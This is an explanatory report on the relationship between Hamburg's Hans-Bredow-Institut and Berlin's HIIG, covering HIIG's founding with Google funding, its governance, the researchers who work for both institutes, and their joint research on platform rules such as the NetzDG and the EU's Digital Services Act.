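# The Hans-Bredow-Institut and the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG)

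## What part did the Hans-Bredow-Institut play in founding HIIG?

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) is a research institute in Hamburg that studies public communication, from radio and television to search engines and social networks. Its two main fields are communication science and law. The broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk and Universität Hamburg set it up in May 1950 as a foundation under civil law, according to HBI's *Organisation, Financing and History*, and named it after Hans Bredow, a broadcasting commissioner of the Weimar Republic. The foundation has no endowment. Since 2019 HBI has belonged to the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes outside the universities, and the federal government and the German states (Länder) pay for its basic running costs.

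The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) is some sixty years younger than the Hans-Bredow-Institut. It is a non-profit limited company (gGmbH) in Berlin that studies how the internet and society change each other, with a particular interest in innovation and governance. Google provided its initial funding. Since 2025, three German foundations have supplied its institutional funding, which supports the institute as a whole. It also raises about three million euros a year in third-party funding for individual projects, according to an HIIG press release (2025).

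HBI helped to found HIIG. It provided one of the four researchers who first led HIIG but took no share in the company, and a contract has linked the two institutes since 2012. Most of what follows relies on what HBI, HIIG and Google have published about themselves. The outside accounts are mostly about funding.

### From the announcement to the contracts

On 16 February 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman and chief executive, announced that Google would fund a centre for debate about the internet and society, "literally to the tune of millions of euros". He was giving a speech at Humboldt University in Berlin, *Google in Europe* (Schmidt, 2011), and described the plan in only a few sentences, without naming any partners in them.

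On 11 July, Max Senges (2011), who worked on policy for Google in Germany, named four German research institutions that had agreed to join Google in founding the institute. His post on Google's European blog, *Research Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin*, ranked them in a way that has lasted. Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center were "founding partners" and would each provide a director, while HBI joined "as a co-operation partner".

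All four were to second a researcher, each with a subject:

- Ingolf Pernice of Humboldt University took the internet and constitutional law.
- Jeanette Hofmann of the WZB took internet governance and policy.
- Thomas Schildhauer of the University of the Arts took internet-based innovation and the economy.
- Wolfgang Schulz of HBI took media governance, that is, the rules under which media operate.

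Some of the coverage omitted HBI. The Next Web, in *Google to fund new research into how the Internet affects society* (2011), counted three partner institutions but listed media governance among the new institute's subjects. The Local reported that the institute would start small, with about ten employees in Humboldt's law faculty.

HIIG opened on 25 October 2011 before some 500 guests at Humboldt University. A three-day symposium followed to work out what the institute should study. Senges (2011) wrote that Google had expected about 200 participants and that more than 300 came to the first session. In its post on the opening, Google (2011) captioned a photograph of Schulz, Pernice, Hofmann and Schildhauer as the "four academic directors". Schulz, HBI's researcher, therefore already had the same standing as the other three, whatever HBI's formal rank.

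HBI's formal status was also settled by then. Three days after the opening, *Google-Institut eröffnet* (2011), in the German trade publication Kommune21, used the same terms that HIIG uses today: the three Berlin institutions as founding shareholders and HBI as "integrated cooperation partner". HIIG's transparency report for 2024 gives later dates for the paperwork: 28 March 2012 for the company's entry in the commercial register and 1 July 2012 for the cooperation contract with HBI. It also lists a further contract with HBI dated 1 January 2024. The report doesn't give the terms of either contract, so it is hard to tell from outside what the newer one changed.

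HBI has few ties of this kind. According to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf Aufnahme der Stiftung Hans-Bredow-Institut für Medienforschung* (2018), an assessment by the council that advises Germany's federal and state governments on research, HBI maintained contractual and permanent cooperations with two partners: HIIG and Universität Hamburg, its own co-founder. (The council agreed the factual part of the assessment with HBI, so this is not a wholly independent description either.)

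HIIG gives its founding year as 2011 in its *Research Report 2024* (2025) and in the press release on the new funders, but as 2012 on the *Financing* page of its website. The chronology explains the discrepancy well enough, since HIIG opened in 2011 but became a legal company in 2012. Its history page puts the symposium in October 2011 and the formal establishment "a few months later", and under German law a limited company exists as such only once it is in the commercial register.

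### Founding partner or cooperation partner?

HIIG uses the phrase "founding partner" loosely. On its history page, it describes four institutions, including HBI, joining forces and then refers to "the founding partners" coming together for the symposium, so a reader would naturally count HBI among them. But in *Structure and organisation of the institute*, HIIG identifies the three Berlin institutions as the founding partners and HBI as the integrated cooperation partner.

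Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB were the founding shareholders of the company. HBI was not a shareholder, so legally it was a contractual partner rather than a founder. One can still fairly call it a co-founder in the everyday sense, since it was involved from the July 2011 announcement onwards and supplied a quarter of the academic leadership. HIIG gives no reason for the difference in status in its account of its history. The reason may simply be that Google had promised a Berlin institute and all three shareholders are Berlin institutions.

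The difference still matters because it affects who oversees HIIG's governing body, the Foundation Internet and Society (Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft), which dates from 1 January 2015. The three founding shareholders each have a permanent seat on its seven-member supervisory board. A fourth seat belongs to GFI, the non-profit company through which Google funds internet research. The board elects the other three members from academia, politics and society.

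HBI has no seat on the board, so unlike the company that paid for the institute, it has no vote when the board elects those members or its own chair. HBI's influence comes through Schulz, one of the two members of the foundation's executive board, which legally represents the foundation and manages its budget. However, Schulz holds that position as an academic director of HIIG, and HIIG mentions no right of HBI to fill it.

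### Google's money and the objection to it

Google first pledged 4.5 million euros over three years. The Associated Press (2011) reported the figure on 11 July 2011 in a story about Humboldt University's announcement, adding that the group would look for other sponsors afterwards. The Next Web also attributed the figure to the university. In September 2013 Google extended its funding early, guaranteeing it for 2014 to 2016 with an option for 2017 to 2019, according to HIIG's *Institute for Internet and Society secures long-term funding* (2013). By July 2021 the total had reached almost 14 million euros, according to an investigation by the New Statesman (2021). At the original rate of 1.5 million euros a year, that total would cover a little over nine years, so the annual sum seems to have stayed roughly the same.

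Google remained the main institutional funder until 2023. In October 2025 HIIG announced four million euros in funding from the Joachim Herz Stiftung, the Stiftung Mercator and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie to help it reorganise its work around four research focuses. The press release doesn't give the period this funding covers, so it is hard to compare with Google's earlier funding.

From the beginning people asked what Google wanted in return. The company had just been through a long quarrel in Germany over Street View, its street-level photo service, which some senior politicians had vowed to stop. Many saw the institute as a way to make amends, according to DW's *Google in Berlin* (2011). Google spokesman Ralph Bremer admitted to "a bit of a rough ride" but rejected the word "appeasement" and called the institute a signal of commitment to Germany. In February, Schmidt had predicted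 that the project would strengthen both the web and Google.

The objection to Google's funding was that the company was paying for research on its own regulation. The Local reported in 2011 that the researchers wanted to launch a "Regulation Watch" to compare internet rules country by country. The fullest statement of the objection is *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, published in March 2018 by the Tech Transparency Project of the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group. The report pointed out that HIIG opened after German policymakers had grown worried about Google's power, and that Google had given it at least nine million euros. The full version added that Google at first supplied all of the institute's money. By the time the report came out, HIIG had published more than 240 scholarly papers, many of them on questions that affected Google's profits, and it ran a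 journal with Google's support. The group also charged that Google's policy executives had helped steer research priorities at the European institutes the company had helped create.

The number of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because an institute for internet and society could hardly avoid subjects that matter to Google, and counting topics doesn't show whether the conclusions favored Google. The charge about policy executives is more serious because it concerns who chooses the research questions.

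Some criticism of corporate funding doesn't depend on interference by the funder. Researchers at institutes that receive money from large technology companies told the New Statesman that they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders, but one, who stayed anonymous, said the companies tend to look for academics who are already uncritical. In *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, AlgorithmWatch likened the way HIIG was funded to older industries' support for research, including the tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research and the think tanks that ExxonMobil paid for. Neither the researcher's remark nor the tobacco comparison is evidence that HIIG's findings were skewed.

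Accounts differ on who picked the first four researchers, which matters if selection is the concern. DW wrote that Google had appointed them. Senges wrote that each institution would second its own, which would mean that HBI chose Schulz. His account is more specific, but it comes from Google. Even on that account, Google would still have chosen the institutions, and in its post on the opening the company wrote of having found "great institutions and great personalities as partners".

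The directors were on secondment, so they had somewhere to go back to. In *Internet research* (2011), Pernice told DW that he would return to European law if Google ever disliked his work, and joked that for the moment he was the one exploiting Google. Jens Ohlig of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, thought Germany needed such an institute but feared that universities might treat "this Google Institute" as a reason to stop thinking about the internet themselves.

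### What HIIG offers in reply

Google promised at the opening not to interfere with the research, and its executive David Drummond told the press that anyone would be free to use the results. The founders also set up one entity to do the research and a separate one to handle the sponsorship.

HIIG has since published funding rules under which funders have no influence on research or appointments. HIIG publishes all results, decides how to publish them, and includes the rules in every funding agreement. The research directors, who are professors with posts at other institutions, set the research agenda, and an international advisory board reviews it. Niva Elkin-Koren of Tel Aviv University has chaired the board since 2012.

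These rules directly address pressure on a researcher or a result. They do less about the initial choice of people and partners, which no later rule could undo. HIIG itself both wrote the rules and reports on them.

HIIG's transparency report for 2024, however, still lists a Google representative on the foundation's supervisory board, Sabine Frank, the company's director of government affairs and public policy for the German-speaking countries. The year before, HIIG listed Eveline Metzen, who had the same job title. In both years, then, the person in GFI's seat came from the part of Google that deals with governments and regulation, which is close to what the Campaign for Accountability complained about.

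The GFI representative has one of the board's seven votes. Board members are unpaid and take no instructions, and the directors set the research agenda. GFI has kept its seat after Google's funding ended. HIIG described that funding as "initial and ongoing" in its 2023 report and only as "initial" in its 2024 report, but it still lists a GFI representative as a board member on the same page that introduces the three new foundations.

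### HBI's public money

HBI is mainly publicly funded. The federal government and the Länder each pay half of its institutional funding, which came to about 2.05 million euros in 2023, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf strategische Erweiterung des Leibniz-Instituts für Medienforschung* (2024). Third-party funding brought in another 2.46 million. Businesses supplied 7.9 per cent of that, just under 200,000 euros. HBI will receive an extra 10.3 million euros in public funding for 2026 to 2029, and an extra 3.3 million a year from 2030.

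At least every seven years, the federal government and the Länder check whether HBI still qualifies for its funding, and the experts who evaluate it may have no affiliation with any Leibniz institute, as HBI explains. After the latest evaluation, the senate of the Leibniz Association recommended in November 2024 that the funding continue, according to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Leibniz-Einrichtungen in München, Mannheim, Bremerhaven, Dortmund und Hamburg evaluiert* (2024).

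HBI's finances were tighter in 2011. It told the Wissenschaftsrat that it had been under heavy pressure to win project money just to cover its core budget, until Hamburg raised its grants between 2012 and 2015. HBI has also always had ties to the organisations it studies. A broadcaster co-founded it, and in 2016 broadcasters and advertising companies still provided about 0.5 million of its 2.7 million euros of income, less than a fifth. Two public broadcasters, Norddeutscher Rundfunk and Zweites Deutsches Fernsehen, now have representatives on its nine-member board of trustees, alongside officials from the ministries that fund it and a media regulator. Their role somewhat resembles Google's seat at HIIG, though Google initially supplied all of HIIG's income.

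## Who works at both institutes, and how is the work divided?

HBI owns no share of HIIG and has no vote on its supervisory board, so it is involved in the Berlin institute mostly through people who work for both. Two lawyers, Wolfgang Schulz and Matthias Kettemann, hold senior posts at each. They work on similar questions, and the two institutes' work overlaps most on those questions.

### Wolfgang Schulz

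Schulz studied law and journalism in Hamburg and has taught at the university's law faculty since 1997. He joined HBI's board in July 2001, according to HIIG's profile *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, and now chairs it as scientific director.

Schulz took on two more posts within four months of HIIG's opening in October 2011. In November he became professor of media law and public law at Universität Hamburg. The university and HBI jointly fill this chair, which focuses on research at HBI, according to HBI's profile *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*. HBI dates his appointment as a director of HIIG to February 2012, but Google had already presented him as one in October 2011, so the appointment probably just became formal in February.

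He also sits on the executive board of HIIG's foundation, with Thomas Schildhauer. The board met twice in 2024, and its members received no pay for serving on it, according to HIIG's *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember 2024*.

HIIG's research directors set the research agenda and speak for the institute on scientific questions. They elect a spokesperson from among themselves, and one or two of them also serve as managing directors. In 2024 Jeanette Hofmann was a managing director alongside Karina Preiß, who runs the administration. That year HIIG paid each full research director what it calls an expense allowance of 2,000 euros a month, and spokespersons another 500. The basic allowance comes to 24,000 euros a year, much less than a professor's salary. This and Schulz's chair, which centres on HBI, suggest that his main post is in Hamburg and that HIIG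 is a substantial side job.

The 2024 list of directors included Hofmann, Schildhauer and Schulz, who had all been there since the beginning, and Björn Scheuermann, an associated director without the allowance, who held a post in Darmstadt. Humboldt University therefore had no research director on the list, although it was a founding shareholder, while HBI had one despite owning no shares.

### Matthias Kettemann

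Kettemann specialises in internet law and studied in Graz, in Geneva and at Harvard. At HBI he leads the research programme on how rules emerge in online spaces and a research group on opinion formation. At HIIG he is head of research for new technologies and the future of law. Since autumn 2021 he has also held a chair in innovation, theory and philosophy of law at the University of Innsbruck.

Besides those three institutions in two countries, HBI's profile *Prof. Dr. Matthias C. Kettemann, LL.M. (Harvard)* mentions a quantum ethics lab in Innsbruck, a research group at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science.

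Kettemann's main post is harder to identify than Schulz's. HBI lists his HIIG job under "Other Activities". HIIG's *Research Report 2025* lists him among its "fellows and associates", whereas Schulz appears in the main staff list. Scheuermann is also among the associates, so the label probably means that someone works mainly elsewhere, not that they are junior. The Innsbruck chair is the most likely candidate for Kettemann's main post.

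### Jarren, Hasebrink and other links

Otfried Jarren, a communication researcher and former director of HBI, chaired the supervisory board of HIIG's foundation for many years. HIIG interviewed him in its magazine, HIIG's *encore 2020/2021*. He recalled hearing early about Google's plan for an institute because of his "institutional and personal connections" to HBI. He welcomed the money, but thought HIIG would have to show visibly that it wasn't carrying out Google's projects. In his view it had managed this through good research and good governance. (He was, of course, partly judging his own work.)

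Jarren had close ties to HBI when he led the board, but he didn't represent HBI, which has no seat there. That link has since ended. Abraham Bernstein had taken over as chair by 2024, and Felix Streiter of the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung succeeded him that June.

Uwe Hasebrink is HIIG's ombudsperson, to whom employees and young researchers can turn with questions about good scientific practice. HIIG doesn't give his institution, but he and Schulz co-wrote a 2013 HBI study, with others, on whether the internet was becoming the leading medium. The connection is delicate because a researcher with a complaint about one of Schulz's projects would take it to Schulz's former co-author. The deputy ombudsperson, Ulrike Hentschel, could presumably step in.

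Other people may well work at both institutes, but HIIG's list of staff and associates doesn't include their other employers. Two possible cases are Katharina Mosene, on HIIG's staff, who edited a book with Kettemann in 2019 that both institutes published, and Martin Fertmann, an HIIG associate, who has written about platform regulation with both Kettemann and Schulz. These publications don't show that either of them holds a post at HBI.

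### Subjects

HBI told the Wissenschaftsrat for the 2018 assessment that HIIG concentrated on innovation and governance, while HBI concentrated on the public sphere and democracy. It said both institutes studied governance, but HIIG combined this with research on innovation and entrepreneurship, and HBI with empirical research on communication.

HBI has three research programmes and a methods lab. The directory of German research institutions, GERiT's *Leibniz Institute for Media Research*, gives the programmes' English names:

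- "Transformation of Public Communication" looks at how people form opinions now that newsrooms share the job of informing them with search engines, social networks and users themselves. HBI's German part of the Reuters Institute's international survey of news use belongs here.
- "Regulatory Structures and the Emergence of Rules in Online Spaces" is Kettemann's programme. It distinguishes four things that regulate behaviour online: statutes, contracts, social norms and technical code.
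- "Knowledge for the Media Society" covers growing up with digital media, health communication, media history and public service media. One of its projects, EU Kids Online, studies children's internet use in more than 30 European countries.

HIIG announced four new focuses in October 2025. "Democratic Change and Knowledge" covers how digitalisation affects trust in facts and democratic decision-making. "AI and Society" is about how to make AI systems transparent and useful to the public. "New Technologies and the Future of Law", Kettemann's focus, covers how the legal system and technologies such as AI and quantum computing affect each other. "Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Society" deals with the responsibilities of business. HIIG kept its old structure through 2025 and left the details of the new one for 2026.

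Much of the two institutes' work doesn't overlap. HBI has studied how German radio dealt with refugees and expellees after 1945. In 2025 HIIG completed projects on AI in nursing and on how city governments use air quality data, and interviewed 27 people in marketing and human resources about generative AI.

The two institutes' work overlaps in law and democracy. Kettemann's programme in Hamburg and his focus in Berlin both deal with how law should handle digital technology and the companies behind it. HIIG's focus on democratic change also covers ground that HBI had described as its own speciality. HBI, in turn, told the Wissenschaftsrat that its expansion would make it more than a media research institute, and that it wanted to develop new ways of regulating platforms and AI. The distinction that HBI drew for the 2018 assessment is therefore much less clear now.

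### Disciplines

HBI has combined communication research with law since 1979, and the Wissenschaftsrat considered the combination unique in Germany. Each discipline had one central professorship in 2024. Computer science is due to become the third discipline from about 2028, through a professorship shared with Universität Hamburg's computer science department. The search for a professor was under way in autumn 2026, according to HBI's job advertisement for a head of IT, *Leiter\*in IT (m/w/d)*.

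Since 2020, HBI's methods lab has brought in people from computer science to analyse large quantities of social media data. But HBI conceded to the Wissenschaftsrat that its work between law and computer science, though fruitful, had remained largely exploratory and hadn't produced shared theory or methods. The council thought adding computer science was indispensable for an institute that wants to understand communication on platforms. For the planned expansion as a whole, HBI applied for 29.7 additional full-time posts by 2029, more than the 28.8 its core budget paid for at the end of 2023.

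HIIG has had a wider mix of disciplines from the start, because one of its first four directors worked on innovation and the economy. Its innovation group publishes in management journals such as the *Journal of Management Studies*. HIIG's publications for 2025 also include computer science, such as a paper on the social network Bluesky that Scheuermann co-wrote. They include research in HBI's home discipline too, such as a study of perceived misinformation in 24 countries that Sami Nenno, an HIIG associate, co-wrote.

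Once HBI has its computer science professor, business research will probably be the clearest disciplinary difference left between the two institutes. HBI will still be more established in communication research, with long-running surveys and an academic journal it has edited since 1953.

### Who hosts, pays and publishes?

The institutes don't seem to have a standard arrangement for joint work. An early joint project, *Social Media Governance*, ran from 2013 to 2015. HBI funded it from its own budget and worked with HIIG and the University of Haifa. The researchers analysed the law and surveyed Facebook users in Germany and Israel about posting pictures that might infringe someone's privacy or copyright. Of the four kinds of rules that HBI distinguishes, technical code was especially important. The Wissenschaftsrat reported that the way Facebook had built its software played a key role in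 how users managed their privacy.

HIIG has often hosted the more recent projects. With money from the Stiftung Mercator, it manages a research network on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online platforms. Two of its research groups run a project on human involvement in automated decisions. HIIG's profile *Matthias C. Kettemann, Prof. Dr. LL.M. (Harvard)* lists both among his current projects.

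HBI has published much of what Schulz and Kettemann write together. Their 2020 pilot study of how Facebook makes its rules was an HBI working paper. HIIG lists Platform://Democracy among its completed projects, but HBI published the 2023 volume that the two edited for it.

There are plenty of exceptions, such as Schulz's work on the NetzDG, Germany's 2017 law on removing unlawful content from social networks. He commented on the draft law on HBI's website in 2017, then wrote a paper on the law for HIIG's discussion series in 2018. In 2019 he co-edited HBI's collection of its expert opinions on the law. HIIG lists all three among his publications.

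Both institutes also cite the same project as part of their work. HIIG lists *The Ethics of Digitalisation* among its completed projects and hosted the project's opening event in August 2020. HBI told the Wissenschaftsrat that workshops from a project of the same name were an example of how it involves people outside academia in its research. Both claims may be correct, since people from both institutes took part, but a combined tally of the institutes' achievements could count the project twice.

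### Other partners and outside opinions

Besides HIIG, HBI works with the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which also studies digitalisation and society. In August 2026 they announced a joint project on "epistemic trust", the ability to trust reliable sources and take part in democratic debate on that basis. The German Research Foundation (DFG) is providing about 600,000 euros over 36 months, according to HBI (2026). The researchers will survey 13- to 17-year-olds and work out how far the state can go in protecting them from disinformation without restricting their freedom of expression and information. Judith Möller, a scientific director of HBI, leads the project with Clara Iglesias Keller of the Weizenbaum Institute.

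This would have fitted well into HIIG's focus on democratic change. HBI's choice of another partner doesn't necessarily indicate a problem between the institutes, since researchers often pick partners for their particular expertise. Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB, which founded HIIG, also belong to the group of seven institutions that runs the Weizenbaum Institute.

Outsiders have said little about the partnership itself. The most direct judgment comes from the Wissenschaftsrat, which in 2018 called HBI's connections to HIIG and the University of Bremen "particularly fruitful" (*besonders fruchtbar*). It carries more weight than the institutes' own praise because the panel was independent and had visited HBI. But it is only one sentence, with no reasons given, in an assessment of whether HBI should join the Leibniz Association. The Leibniz Association's later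 evaluation had a similar purpose.

Without the terms of the cooperation contracts, it is also unclear whether HBI has a right to one of the research directorships or whether Schulz holds his on personal merit.

### What shared leaders bring, and what they cost

HBI mainly gains reach. The Wissenschaftsrat found in 2024 that HBI was too small to accept all the offers of cooperation it received. It also urged HBI to become more visible internationally in research on regulation, and named the DSA as one of the relevant EU laws. HIIG's DSA research network gives Kettemann, and through him HBI, a place in that research without HBI having to build its own network. HIIG in turn gets experienced media lawyers for a modest allowance. Jarren thought HIIG's great advantage as a private institute was that it could act quickly, "without long committee debates".

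The most obvious drawback is that the collaboration depends on two people. Schulz has been on HBI's board for 25 years and at HIIG since it was founded, and Kettemann has at least three jobs. One or both of them are named on nearly all the recent joint work described here, although this somewhat exaggerates their role because much of that work comes from their own publication lists. If both left, the contract would remain in place, but it's not clear how much of the research would continue.

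Schulz chairs HBI's board and sits on the board of HIIG's foundation, so he also has an interest on both sides whenever the two institutes negotiate. HIIG is partly protected because Preiß, rather than the research directors, represents the company in everything except scientific questions.

Unclear credit matters more here than it usually does when academics hold two posts, because the institutes have had such different funders. Schulz wrote about the NetzDG for both while Google, whose subsidiary YouTube had to comply with the law, was HIIG's main institutional funder. There's no sign that this affected what he wrote, but a reader of one of the HBI papers who knew only about HBI's public money would not have known that Google funded his other institute.

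HBI's expansion should make it less dependent on Schulz. The Wissenschaftsrat supported a plan to give all of HBI's full professors, including the new computer scientist, a place on the institute's board. The expansion may do less for HBI's partnership with HIIG, because the planned professorships are joint posts with Universität Hamburg, not HIIG.

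## What has their joint research found about platform rules?

Much public debate takes place on services such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, whose owners write and enforce their own rules about speech. HBI and HIIG are both interested in who should have that power. Researchers call this field platform governance. It covers the rules that platforms make for users and those that states make for platforms.

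Kettemann and Schulz noted in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (2020) that American courts regularly ruled against users who sued to get deleted posts or accounts back. But a growing number of German courts had decided that Facebook and YouTube generally couldn't remove lawful opinions, or at least had to treat users equally.

### The NetzDG

The NetzDG, or Network Enforcement Act, left the decisions to the platforms but put them under pressure to remove illegal content. It applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. When a user complained about a post, the network had 24 hours to remove it if it was "manifestly unlawful" and generally seven days if it was unlawful but less obviously so. A post counted as unlawful if it broke one of 22 provisions of the criminal code, such as those on insult and incitement to hatred. A network that didn't handle complaints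 properly risked a fine of up to 50 million euros.

The two institutes' main critique is *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online* (Schulz, 2018), which HIIG published as a discussion paper and HBI included in its 2019 collection on the law. Schulz was concerned that the law endangered free expression by giving platforms a reason to delete too much. Platforms could be fined for leaving illegal posts online but not for deleting legal ones, so deleting was the safe choice when a deadline approached.

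Context makes this worse, because the same words can be an insult in one post and satire in another. Schulz (2019) argued in *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries* that whether such laws limit speech proportionately depends heavily on how well platforms can judge context. He drew on a 2018 recommendation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, for alternatives to the NetzDG.

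The law's defenders, including the German government, replied that all 22 offences it covered were already crimes. They also pointed out that the fines were for systematic failures, not single mistakes, and that platforms could take longer over difficult cases or refer them to a recognised self-regulation body.

The first figures, from the platforms' own reports for the first half of 2018, show that YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11 per cent. This suggests that platforms weren't deleting everything users complained about. But the argument remains unsettled because the figures don't show how many of the removed posts were legal. Platforms also removed many posts under their own rules, and the reports didn't necessarily include those removals.

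The EU's DSA has applied to online platforms of all kinds since February 2024, and Germany repealed nearly all of the NetzDG that May. The DSA sets no 24-hour or seven-day deadline, but platforms must handle reports of illegal content promptly and carefully, explain their decisions and let users challenge them. This addresses much of Schulz's objection, though platforms still have an incentive to delete, since the largest can be fined up to six per cent of their worldwide turnover.

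### Inside Facebook's rule-making

Most posts that platforms remove break the platform's own rules, and outsiders knew little about how companies wrote those rules. HBI tried to find out in a 2020 study of Facebook, which it paid for itself.

Facebook let Kettemann sit in on meetings of its Product Policy team for a week in late August 2019. He observed without taking part, and the staff knew why he was there. He also interviewed employees, read documents and joined further meetings online that autumn. He made 751 numbered notes, and the project followed 15 rule changes. Because he was a lawyer, the researchers wrote a detailed guide beforehand to stop him from seeing legal rules everywhere.

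A typical rule change went through these steps:

1. Staff noticed a problem, for example through content moderators, outside research or a trend in society.
2. A coordinator presented it at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 people at headquarters and 75 in other offices.
3. A working group reviewed research and consulted academics and campaign groups. It also sought feedback from senior management.
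4. The forum adopted or rejected the proposal.
5. Facebook trained its moderators and published the new rule.

Kettemann and Schulz concluded that Facebook was building its own legal order, largely without reference to national law or international human rights. One employee admitted, "We are making rules up." Even employees with a background in human rights didn't cite specific human rights norms in the meetings. The main value was "voice", Facebook's word for people's ability to express themselves.

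The researchers thought Facebook consulted outsiders because it really wanted to write better rules, not just to defend itself. But Facebook chose whom to consult, usually kept their names confidential and tended to return to people who had been helpful before. Some campaign groups struggled with the detail of the proposed rules. Staff worried about leaving regions out, and one asked in a meeting, "Was Africa okay with this?" Kettemann and Schulz still saw a risk that the choice of experts would favour individual rights such as free speech over social rights.

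Most surprisingly, Kettemann never heard anyone use a commercial argument for or against a rule. This is hard to interpret, because staff might have avoided the subject in front of a visitor or discussed it elsewhere. Kettemann and Schulz accepted that commercial success was probably an unstated influence, and they didn't study advertising rules in depth. They also couldn't establish exactly when Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders stepped in.

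The researchers called the study a "snapshot" that didn't allow generalisation. Facebook reviewed the text for confidential information before publication but asked for no cuts. Its agreement with HBI prevents other researchers from checking the notes. The paper also describes Facebook's staff rather warmly, possibly because the researchers spent a week with them. It is good evidence of how the staff saw their work in 2019, but weaker evidence of what finally decided the rules.

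HIIG has instead studied platform rules through documents. In *Platform Governance*, HIIG (2021) announced an archive of thousands of platform policies, so that researchers could compare different companies' rules over time. Such an archive doesn't show why a company changed a rule, but anyone can check it, and it doesn't depend on one company's permission.

### Could outsiders help to write the rules?

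The Facebook study found that the company decided which outsiders to listen to. That finding led to Platform://Democracy, a project that examined whether "platform councils" or other institutions could bring public interests and democratic values into platforms' rule-making. HBI published the project's report in 2023.

A platform council, or social media council, is a group of outsiders who advise a platform on its rules or review its decisions. Members can be experts, representatives of campaign groups or ordinary users. Some proposals give each platform its own council, while others have one council for a whole country or industry. The best-known example is the Oversight Board of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations on the rules.

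The project ran four regional "research clinics", covering Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe, in which invited fellows developed proposals. Kettemann led the project and coordinated the European clinic. HIIG hosted the project, but according to HIIG's *Research Clinic Europe*, the three other team members all worked at HBI.

The ten European fellows included Niklas Eder, who worked for the Oversight Board, and Pierre François Docquir of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that had campaigned for social media councils. The fellows knew the subject well, but some had reasons to favour such councils.

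The case for councils is that without one, a platform writes the rules, enforces them and judges complaints about them. A council can check that power without giving the government control over legal speech. If it makes its members and reasons public, people can also see who influenced a rule, which they usually couldn't with the private conversations at Facebook.

Letting all users vote has already failed once. *A Democracy called Facebook* describes how Facebook began holding votes on its privacy policy in 2009 and abolished them three years later. Fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users took part in the final vote, far below the 30 per cent needed to bind the company. A small council or assembly doesn't need a huge turnout. Meta has tried assemblies too, holding three online with BIT, a British consultancy, on misleading posts about climate change.

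Sceptics ask who would choose the members and whom they would represent. A council can review only a tiny share of the posts a large platform removes. If the company is free to ignore the council, it may do more for the company's reputation than for its users.

Van Drunen (2026) makes a related criticism of EU law in *Institutionalising platform dependence*, an article in HIIG's journal. The European Media Freedom Act gives journalism some protection from platforms' moderation. Van Drunen argues that the act leaves important procedures to the platforms and so risks strengthening their power over journalism, and calls for structural measures instead. Councils could also strengthen platforms' power if platforms set them up and decide what they may discuss.

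### What happens to a removed post?

Suppose a user posts a video of a police officer hitting a demonstrator, and a large platform removes it under its rule against graphic violence. The DSA gives her several ways to respond:

1. The platform must tell her why it removed the video, including which rule she broke and whether it used software to decide.
2. She has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't leave the complaint entirely to software, and must restore the video if she shows that it didn't break the rule.
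3. If that fails, she can take the case to an independent dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. It normally has 90 days to decide and costs her little or nothing, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.
4. She can go to court at any stage.

A council with powers like the Oversight Board's could order the platform to restore the video, but it could also decline to take the case. If it took the case, it might also recommend that the platform allow violent footage of public interest in general. A purely advisory council would discuss only the rule, so her video could stay offline even if the council agreed with her.

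Councils therefore seem better suited to improving rules than to handling complaints. The DSA's procedures are open to every user, but they mostly test whether the platform applied its rule correctly. They can go a little further because the DSA also requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when applying their rules. However, *Brister i skyddet för yttrandefrihet på sociala medier* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a study from Örebro University in Sweden, found gaps in the EU system's protection of free expression.

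### Making the DSA work

Since the DSA was passed, much of the institutes' work has dealt with interpreting and enforcing it. Four HBI researchers, Tobias Mast, Kettemann, Stephan Dreyer and Schulz, edited a 2024 commentary on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. German lawyers and judges use such commentaries to look up what each article of a law means. C.H. Beck published this one, and Mast (2024), in *Publikationen*, gave its planned length as about 1,800 pages. Mast's chapters include one on the article about platforms' terms and conditions.

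Mast also advised the German parliament on the act that put the DSA into practice in Germany. In his *Stellungnahme DDG-E vom 15.01.2024*, he wrote that the government planned too many new posts at the federal criminal police and suggested moving some to the office that coordinates DSA enforcement. He also wanted the act to include a narrow list of the crimes that platforms must report to the federal criminal police.

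The main joint project is now the DSA Research Network, which HIIG and HBI run with the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. One of the network's aims is to recommend reforms early. At a network meeting in April 2026, HBI reported on how the DSA fits with other laws (DSA Research Network, 2026). One example was the Russmedia case, in which the EU's highest court held an online marketplace responsible under data protection law for personal data in a user's advertisement. HBI said it planned to look next at the DSA and AI regulation.

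The network scheduled an invitation-only symposium at HIIG for 3 and 4 December 2026. Its opening topic was whether the DSA can cope with a sudden crisis. In late July, tens of thousands of people tried to cross from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. Within hours, false claims about an open border spread on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, according to HIIG's *Making EU Digital Law Work* (2026), and Russia-linked networks later exploited the events.

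The DSA isn't designed for that speed. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, such as the spread of illegal content, and to have outside auditors check their work. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the resulting reports are long, legalistic and often hard to understand. In a crisis, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to act, but a board of national regulators must recommend it first. That takes time, and a rumour can spread within hours.

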